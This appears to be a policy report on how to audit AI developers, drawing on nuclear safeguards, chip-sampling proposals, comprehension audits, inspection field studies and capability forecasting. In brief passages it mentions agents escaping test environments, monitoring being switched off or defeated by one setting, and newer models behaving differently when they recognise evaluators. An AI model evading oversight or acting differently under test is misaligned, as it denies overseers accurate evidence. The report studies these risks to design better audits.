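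Cochran is right that the one-month goal can't ensure that inspectors stop a well-prepared state from making a bomb out of separated plutonium. The IAEA's replies still justify monthly inspections, but as a means of deterrence and assurance. An AI regulator choosing an audit interval should say whether it expects audits to prevent harm or only to expose violations afterward.

The IAEA hasn't always met its own goals. In 2000 it fully met the timeliness goal at 85% of facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium and partly met it at another 7%, according to Heinonen, a former head of its safeguards department. A facility could count as a partial success if inspectors had completed the required work in more than 70% of the periods. A missed goal reduced confidence that no material had been diverted, though it was not evidence of diversion. The IAEA gave fewer details in its 2010 report,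 and in its 2015 report it no longer stated how often inspectors had met their goals. Heinonen argues that outsiders can't judge the IAEA's conclusions without this information. AI auditors who promise a certain frequency and depth could publish how often they achieved it, even if their findings have to remain confidential.

### Sampling chips

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early attempt to design comparable inspections for AI. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model. Shavit wanted to let governments verify that nobody was using large numbers of specialised chips for a training run that broke agreed rules.

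The proposal has three parts. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments track the sale of chips so nobody can secretly build up a large stock. An inspector can then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for any training done on them.

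The IAEA's formula shows why sampling might work, and why it would catch large runs much more easily than small ones. If a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, an inspector has to examine 230 chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one used in the run. If the run uses only 100 chips, the inspector has to examine 2,277. These figures are not Shavit's, and they assume that every chip in the run has kept a usable record.

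The records also reduce the need for frequent visits. Four audits a year at random times have a 28% chance of catching a trace that disappears after a month, but a 98% chance if it lasts a year. An AI regulator could get much of this benefit by requiring developers to keep tamper-proof logs for longer.

Later work added other methods, partly because developers might tamper with the chips or their software. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compared ten methods, including satellite images, energy monitoring and inspections of data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposed six largely independent layers of verification. Some layers use security features in the chips or separate devices attached to them, while others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several methods resembles the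 IAEA's approach to whole states, since a secret data centre missing from the chip register may still show up in energy records.

Shavit's proposal was about training, but many recent concerns are about how developers use models internally. An agent can break out of a test environment without any forbidden training run, and the chip records would not show whether someone had switched off the agent's monitoring.

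The mailbox is easier to adapt to this problem. Every day, a developer could file a time-stamped record of which models its staff were using, for what purposes and with which safeguards. Auditors could then pick a few days at random and compare the records with the company's logs. They would need standing access to the logs, but they wouldn't have to make surprise visits, because the developer would have filed each record before knowing which days they would check.

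### Sampling people's understanding

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies sampling to a different problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and the staff who approve it may no longer understand it. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering work and questions the people responsible for it, as in an oral examination, without letting them use AI to answer. If they fail, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until they correct the problem.

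The auditors prepare without telling the people concerned, then schedule the meeting too soon for anyone to learn the material. This serves the same purpose as a short-notice nuclear inspection.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
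| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

One paper concludes that 17 audits every three months would take modest effort and would almost certainly reveal a company where 25% of the work would fail an audit. For lower failure rates, it recommends also using warning signs, such as a lack of human review, to choose what to audit.

These numbers don't depend on how much work the company produces, because Bodkin and colleagues are looking for a widespread loss of understanding. The nuclear inspector is looking for a fixed number of dummies, so a larger store means checking more containers. If the danger were one badly understood change among 1,000, the auditors would have to examine 900 of them for a 90% chance of finding it.

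The table also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 in the last case. The calculation also treats failures as independent. Because auditors need time to learn about each team's work, they may be tempted to take several samples from the same team, and would then learn less from each additional sample.

A single failure is also weak evidence of how common failures are. If only 5% of a company's work would fail an audit, there is still a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. A regulator that treated any failure as a sign of a widespread problem would therefore raise many false alarms. Bodkin and colleagues partly avoid this by making the consequences more severe when a team fails repeatedly.

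### What has no counterpart in AI

Experts agree that a bomb requires a certain amount of plutonium, though they may disagree by a factor of eight about how much. Nobody has established an equivalent for AI. Training computation is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, and new tools can make a finished model more capable. Capability thresholds relate more directly to the danger but are harder to apply, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over an early-warning threshold showed.

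Without an agreed dangerous quantity, an auditor doesn't know which D to put into the sampling formula. The auditor may need to check 45 of 1,000 configurations if the danger comes from a general decline in standards, or 900 if it comes from a single unsafe configuration.

The IAEA can base its estimates of conversion time on known industrial processes, and the times in its 2022 glossary are the same as those in the 2001 edition. AI has no measured equivalent. The time between a violation and serious harm depends on what the model can do, who has access to it and which safeguards remain. An escaped agent might do damage within hours, while neglect of safety research might take years to cause harm. An auditor could estimate a critical time from the pace of capability growth, but would have to revise it whenever that pace changed.

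Finally, inspectors cannot count model weights as they count nuclear material. An inventory would reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium, but it would find nothing missing after someone copied a model, because the original would still be there. Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips can run an approved model in the morning and an unapproved one in the afternoon.

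## What field studies of other inspected industries found

The models in earlier sections predict how a company should respond to an audit schedule. Economists have studied how nursing homes, factories, restaurants and cities respond in practice. Behavior between inspections is hard to study because inspectors see a site only during a visit, when its staff may be behaving unusually well. The most informative studies therefore use a second source of data, such as payroll records, satellite images or repeat measurements.

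### Nursing homes between inspections

American nursing homes provide the best evidence on predictable inspection dates. The law requires an unannounced inspection of each home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Teams of up to five inspectors spend about five days looking for more than 200 kinds of violation, and the government publishes the results. Managers don't know the date but can guess it fairly well, because 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. For about the first 35 weeks after an inspection, the chance of another in any given week is close to zero.

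Gandhi and colleagues could follow the homes between inspections because homes must report their daily staffing. They combined these records with measures of care, such as how many residents received antipsychotic drugs, into an index of effort for 2017 to 2019. Effort surges briefly while inspectors are in the building, but otherwise follows a U shape between inspections. It stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors may return to check that problems have been fixed. It is lowest in the middle of the cycle and rises again as the next inspection becomes likely.

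Patient survival from 2013 to 2019 has the same U shape. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with 5.4% lower mortality, mostly among patients in their first 90 days at the home. Patients' health on admission hardly varied over the inspection cycle, so the pattern is unlikely to be the result of homes admitting sicker patients mid-cycle. Homes raised their effort sooner in states with shorter cycles, which suggests they were responding to the risk of inspection.

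Inspection results overstate nursing homes' usual quality because homes step up their efforts during inspections. Chen and Dillender, in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, find that nearly all of the homes' responses to an inspection disappear as soon as it ends. Even so, patients admitted to higher-rated homes are less likely to die. If AI developers behave similarly, an audit on a known date may be more useful for comparing developers' safety than for measuring how safe each one is.

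### How a model produced the 12% figure

Gandhi and colleagues used a model fitted to the data to estimate the effect of switching homes to random inspection dates. They did not observe any homes making this switch.

In the model, a home chooses its effort every week. Effort costs money, and changing it quickly costs more. The home benefits only when inspectors arrive, since more effort beforehand lowers the number of violations it can expect. Gandhi and colleagues used past inspection reports to estimate how much effort improves the results and found that the benefit fades quickly, with the latest week's effort counting for three quarters of the total. They then chose the costs of effort so that homes in the model followed the same U-shaped path as real homes after the 20-week period for return visits.

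In the fitted model, homes' average effort rises when a constant hazard rate replaces the real one and the average interval stays at 53 weeks. Homes respond most strongly to the first few percentage points of weekly inspection risk, so moving some risk from the end of the cycle to the middle adds more effort than it removes.

The table gives the lives saved per year compared with no inspections. The last column shows how much the regulator knows about a home's current quality in an average week, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

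| Inspection dates | Lives saved, current frequency | Lives saved, 25% more inspections | Regulator's knowledge, current frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly predictable | 771 | 973 | 56.3% |
| As predictable as now | 886 | 1,112 | 56.3% |
| Unpredictable | 978 | 1,225 | 54.8% |

Gandhi and colleagues estimate in their May 2026 revision that unpredictable dates save 92 more lives a year than the current system, about as many as 10% more inspections would. The often-cited figure of 12% comes from their first version, published in November 2025, in which the estimate was about 104 lives. The revision's confidence interval, only 88 to 96 lives, clearly understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in the model's parameters but not for the choice of model.

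Both percentages compare random dates with inspections that are already unannounced. The gain would be larger for an AI regulator that started from published dates. In the table, unpredictable inspections at the current frequency save slightly more lives than perfectly predictable ones that are 25% more frequent.

A constant hazard rate would also conflict with the legal maximum of 15 months between inspections. With an average interval of 53 weeks, about 29% of the gaps would exceed that maximum (a calculation not taken from the paper). A regulator could keep the maximum, but homes that had gone 14 months without an inspection would then know to expect one within a month.

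These results fit models in which evidence of a violation can disappear better than models in which the violation persists. Avenhaus and Krieger showed that random dates do not shorten the expected detection time if the inspected party can see each inspection. Nursing homes see every inspection, yet random dates still help in the fitted model. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, however, a violation stays in place until an inspector finds it, while a nursing home can hire extra staff before an inspection and leave little evidence of the months it was understaffed. Ball and Knoepfle, and Varas and colleagues, favour random dates when evidence disappears in this way.

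Varas and colleagues also argue that inspecting on regular dates is the best way to keep a regulator informed. The nursing-home estimates support this, but the advantage is tiny. Nearly half of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between homes, which a regulator learns over the years under any schedule. The rest is short-lived. The estimates imply that half of a typical change fades in about 13 weeks, which is too fast for yearly inspections to track, whether their dates are fixed or random.

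### Pollution on days when nobody measures it

When a schedule is fully public, people can plan around the exact day. Many US air-monitoring stations measure particles only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the full year's calendar in advance. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal road money.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around stations that measured one day in six on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six station closed. On monitored days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less,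 which suggests that local governments were involved. The satellite passed over once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and its images can't show who cut back.

The average gap understates the gaming at the times it was most common. The gap was more than 7% when a county had recently come close to the limit, and almost zero after a period of clean air. An AI developer would likewise have the strongest reason to exploit a known audit date when it was close to failing, so a good record in ordinary times would be weak evidence that predictable audits work.

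Daily monitoring removes the problem. According to the agency's figures, a station costs about $21,000 a year if it runs one day in six and $41,000 if it runs every day, so six times as many measurements cost only about twice as much. The cost of automated checks of a developer's logs probably also rises more slowly than their frequency, since most of the expense is in setting them up.

### A few hours' warning

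Even a short warning can change what inspectors find. In Los Angeles County, hotels, food courts and grocery stores often contain several food businesses. If an inspector visits more than one business at the same site on the same day, those visited after the first may have time to prepare.

Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 9,545 inspections of 1,913 such businesses and compared each business's results across its own inspections. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious ones, when a business was the only one in its building inspected that day than when others were inspected too. The absolute difference was small, about one additional serious violation for every 36 inspections. This comparison probably understates the effect of surprise, since the first business inspected on a multiple-visit day has no warning either.

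Another possible explanation is that an inspector with three kitchens to visit in a day may look less carefully at each, which would also reduce the number of violations found. Makofske shows that poor results at the previous inspection don't explain the difference, but can't separate the effect of warning from that of haste. If warning is the main reason, the result is worrying for AI audits, because a developer that has to arrange an auditor's access gets weeks of notice rather than hours.

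### Doubling the number of inspections

In the nursing-home model, conducting 25% more inspections at the current level of predictability saves 25% more lives. The results of a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat were much less encouraging.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing which plants to visit. Compliance with pollution standards rose only slightly.

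Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result to poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. They used the trial's data to fit a model of how the regulator picks plants. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the model, targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator has poor information about pollution.

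The trial randomized which plants received the extra inspections, whereas the theory of audit timing concerns when a given company is audited, so the result is not evidence against random dates. A regulator can choose which companies to audit based on risk and still keep the dates secret.

The compliance condition suggests another reason for the weak effect. More inspections deter a violation only if a penalty follows, and Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear, even when inspected twice as often. By contrast, each inspection of a nursing home affects its public rating. If AI regulators are unlikely to act on moderate violations, doubling the number of audits may achieve as little as it did in Gujarat.

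Extra inspections may also save more lives when their dates are harder to predict. The nursing-home estimates imply that 25% more inspections would save 202 additional lives a year if dates were perfectly predictable, 226 if they were as predictable as they are now, and 247 if they were unpredictable. Gandhi and colleagues describe extra inspections as 50% more effective when dates are unpredictable, but their estimates support that figure only if it includes the gain from switching to unpredictable dates. Without that gain, extra inspections are about 9% more effective on unpredictable dates than on current ones.

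In Varas and colleagues' model, random inspection dates add little once inspections are frequent enough to motivate the firm by themselves. Nursing homes seem to be far from that point, since the simulations show their effort still rising even with 50% more inspections than now.

### How auditors are chosen and paid

The same regulator also relied on private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. An auditor who filed a false report could in theory lose its licence, but plants could buy a favourable report for less than it cost to measure the pollution.

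*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a reform on 473 plants over two years. Half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) instead of the usual 24,000 or so. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their results were closer to the engineers'.

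Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but repeat measurements at some of the plants showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had therefore reported at most about one violation in eight. Most of their figures were just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing worse auditors with better ones. Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other plants, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

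Auditors visited plants in both groups three times a year, on dates the plants knew in advance. The reform therefore reduced pollution without making the audits more frequent or less predictable, although the engineers' repeat measurements added some surprise visits. In the compliance condition, the reform raised the detection probability d, which had been so low that extra audits of the old kind would have had almost no effect.

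The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts together. Auditors' pay nearly doubled when checks on their work began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked, and an auditor who wanted the plant's business next year would stay lenient despite the checks. About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit report in the first year. Honest reports also mattered to the plants because the regulator was willing to act. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial.

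The results support Bova and colleagues' theoretical argument against paying auditors for each violation they catch. In Gujarat, the bonus depended on accuracy, so an auditor could earn it at a clean plant as easily as at a dirty one. Their preferred scheme also requires the government to discover violations that its auditors missed, and the repeat measurements in Gujarat provided a way to do this.

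### Inspectors who come back

An auditor may become less effective over time even if the company being audited has no say in the auditor's pay. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined seven years of government inspections of American medical device factories. Poor inspection results generally predicted later product recalls, but they became unreliable as an investigator gained experience of a particular factory. The hazard rate of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to the same factory than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

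INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, says the study covered 4,767 inspections and estimates that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. That estimate assumes that an investigator's familiarity with a factory causes the recalls. But investigators were not assigned at random, and agencies may send the same one back to factories that are already in trouble. That pattern of assignment is a weaker explanation for the finding that inspection results predict recalls less well after repeated visits by the same investigator.

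In the game-theory models, every audit usually has the same chance of detecting a problem. If an auditor's familiarity with a company lowers that chance, a second audit by the same person adds less than the first. But in AI, familiarity also has large benefits. The METR employee who found that changing one setting defeated Anthropic's monitoring had spent three weeks working inside the company. A medical-device inspector can learn most of the job at other factories, while an AI evaluator has to learn each developer's internal systems. Rotating auditors could therefore mean losing more useful knowledge in AI than in manufacturing.

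Repeat checks like those used in Gujarat may be a better compromise. One team could stay with a developer and build up knowledge while a different team repeated a random fifth of the first team's tests. Needing two qualified teams is still a serious constraint, because far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model than the 42 private audit firms Gujarat had in the first year of the trial.

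### What does not carry over to AI developers

These studies could detect modest effects because they covered many similar sites. The nursing-home estimates use data from about 15,500 inspections a year. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator that changed its audit schedule might never learn whether compliance had improved by 10%.

An average effect is also a poor guide to what one company will do. In theory, a company switches abruptly from violating to complying once the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from the violation. Studies of thousands of sites can still show a smooth response because the sites differ in how much they gain. A 10% improvement might mean that every site does slightly better or that one site in ten changes completely. A frontier developer might not react to 10% more audits, or it might abandon a violation that was barely profitable.

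Inspectors in these industries also know what to look for. The manual for nursing-home inspections runs to almost 900 pages, and the harm from particles in the air doesn't change from year to year. AI auditors may face dangers that didn't exist at the previous audit. A regulator in Gujarat can target the plants that polluted most in the past, but a developer's past record may be of little use in assessing a new capability.

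Harm also accumulates differently. In a nursing home, each week of poor care adds a little to the death rate, so raising average effort is a sensible goal. Average effort matters less if a single lapse can cause a disaster. An AI developer that was careful for 51 weeks and careless for one could do more harm than a developer that was slightly careless all year. Random audit dates could raise the first developer's average effort without any audit falling in the week it was careless.

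Finally, researchers could judge these inspections by deaths, satellite readings and product recalls. Auditors can't compare AI audit schedules by counting the most serious harms, because audits are supposed to prevent those harms from ever happening. They could instead collect daily figures from developers, similar to the nursing homes' payroll records, on how many hours staff spent on safety testing, what share of AI agents' activity the monitoring software covered, and how long alerts waited for a human to read them. If those measures worsened after each audit and improved before the next, auditors would have direct evidence that their dates were too predictable.

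## How predictable AI capability gains have been

An audit describes a developer's models and safeguards at the time of the examination. Its conclusions are easier to rely on later if someone can predict roughly how capable the developer's models will be in three, six or twelve months.

People call several kinds of surprise a discontinuity. The underlying ability may jump, so that a new model is much better than the trend in earlier models implied. Ability may also improve steadily while the test score stays near zero and then shoots up because of how the test awards points. Or ability may improve steadily until a model is just good enough to do something dangerous. Only the first kind means that the trend has failed as a forecast.

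### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It calls these abilities emergent and argues that nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for nearly right answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same family of models improved smoothly. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time would get only 11% of ten-digit answers entirely right. At 95% per digit, it would get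 60% of the answers right, and at 99%, it would get 90%.

Later work supported parts of both positions. In 2024, Du, Zeng and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. That year, Snell, Wallace and colleagues trained small models specifically on a task and measured how much earlier the ability appeared. In some cases, this let them predict when the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

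Strict scoring can also be realistic. Suppose a break-in to a computer network takes 100 steps, and a single uncorrected error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in 13% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90%. An attacker gains little from an almost completed break-in, so a smooth improvement in reliability can make a model much more dangerous within a release or two.

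### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the human completion time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

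GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That number measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model usually works several times faster. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest, so the horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every two-hour task.

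*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

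The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those task times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

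Equal multiples on METR's chart also represent unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while longer tasks became steadily harder. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steep stretch of the chart may partly reflect the choice of tasks.

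Tests also run out of hard tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

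The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the later gains by nearly half. Epoch AI also finds that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding success on practice tasks) to work through a problem before they answer.

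Progress accelerated on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Other abilities may have improved more slowly.

Each score on the index is uncertain by several points. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch has since changed its statistical method to get better-justified error ranges and compare models directly, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

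### A model seven months ahead of the trend

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the claim about hacking ability using about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, combined into a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

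Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw in software. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its model for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real.

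Other data on curl suggest that more searching explains part of the rise. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) counts 9 flaws reported in curl in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 up to 24 June. Fifteen of the 36 had some link to AI, compared with the single flaw from Mythos Preview. Attacks have grown more slowly. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that the security firm Vulncheck knew attackers had exploited rose by 10%, while the number of newly disclosed flaws rose by 45%. However, attacks often come months or years later.

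*Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos Preview did not break the trend, once one allows for its larger size and the time that had passed. In its account, the real break was that developers could make models bigger again, and the model also crossed a threshold at which its hacking ability became frightening. *5 Takes on Mythos* also describes a dangerous threshold effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. These accounts are compatible with Epoch's estimate, because a model can reach a threshold seven months before the trend would have, which leaves defenders seven months less to prepare.

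### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Progress in mathematics was even harder to foresee. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Part of that apparent suddenness comes from the percentage scale. If the odds of solving a problem had grown by the same factor every month, the score would have risen by about 3 percentage points in the first month, 12 in a month near the middle and just over 1 in the last (a calculation not taken from Epoch or QbitAI). A straight-line projection from the first month's gain would have predicted a score of 44% in September 2026. Steady growth in the odds would therefore have looked like a jump in the score. The test can now measure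 almost no further progress.

Counting resolved open problems is a way to measure progress in mathematics without a benchmark. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. In the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Some of the increase is probably a threshold effect, because a problem counts only once it is resolved, and a slightly better model may finish many proofs that its predecessor could only begin.

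Experts expected AI to progress, but more slowly than it did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, recalls that AI still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024. It correctly predicted that AI would soon solve problems no human had solved, but gave no date or number. In August 2026, METR's note on discovery checked several famous lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped solve that year. It called this weak evidence of an acceleration. Those lists included the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved with internal Claude models three months later.

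The same note covers seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, from chess programs to the training of small language models. None had clearly sped up, although the note's contributors had expected acceleration and AI had contributed to some of the efforts. The public record may be incomplete, since AI companies have good reason to keep such improvements secret.

### Why training compute is a weaker warning sign

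Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He adds that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high and that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains. Outsiders who watched only for training runs above 10^26 operations could therefore have missed important models.

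Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed for the same result fell about 44-fold, or by half every 13 months. At that rate, two years after a model is trained at a fixed compute threshold, a developer could match it with little more than a quarter of the compute. The rate may differ at the frontier, because the study used small models and fairly easy tests.

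Reinforcement learning weakens another early indicator, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't register what the model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these examples, with ability measured on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index:

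| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores lower than both o1 and o3.

The rate at which loss falls can also change abruptly. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of these figures. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Over six months, the old line predicts a fall of 0.011 and the new one 0.078. This is the clearest sign of an abrupt change in a measure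 close to underlying ability, though it covers one company and one kind of text, and Cotra and Denain chose the date of the change after seeing the data.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this loss. Kaplan objects that developers can change the measured loss by altering how they train and test a model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Kaplan also warns that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company's total compute may therefore predict how fast it can improve its models better than the compute used in a single training run predicts what that model can do.

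### Unreleased models and misleading tests

Most public trends cover released models, but developers may already be using stronger ones. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 mentions an unreleased "Model 2". According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra also solved major open problems in mathematics before the model's release. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices of an existing OpenAI model.

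Public measurements arrive even later. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, takes at least one to two weeks per evaluation, and skips some models. In summer 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

A model can also improve a great deal between an early test and its release. People disagreed about Mythos Preview partly because some evaluators had tested an early version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks then in use also didn't show much difference between the two models, because both scored close to the maximum.

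Other tests understate ability because the evaluator hasn't given the model the right tools or enough time. To reduce this problem, METR tries different set-ups on a small group of tasks before each full evaluation. Models may also behave differently when they recognise who is testing them. Older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning, but Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that newer ones no longer do, so evaluators have one less way to notice it.

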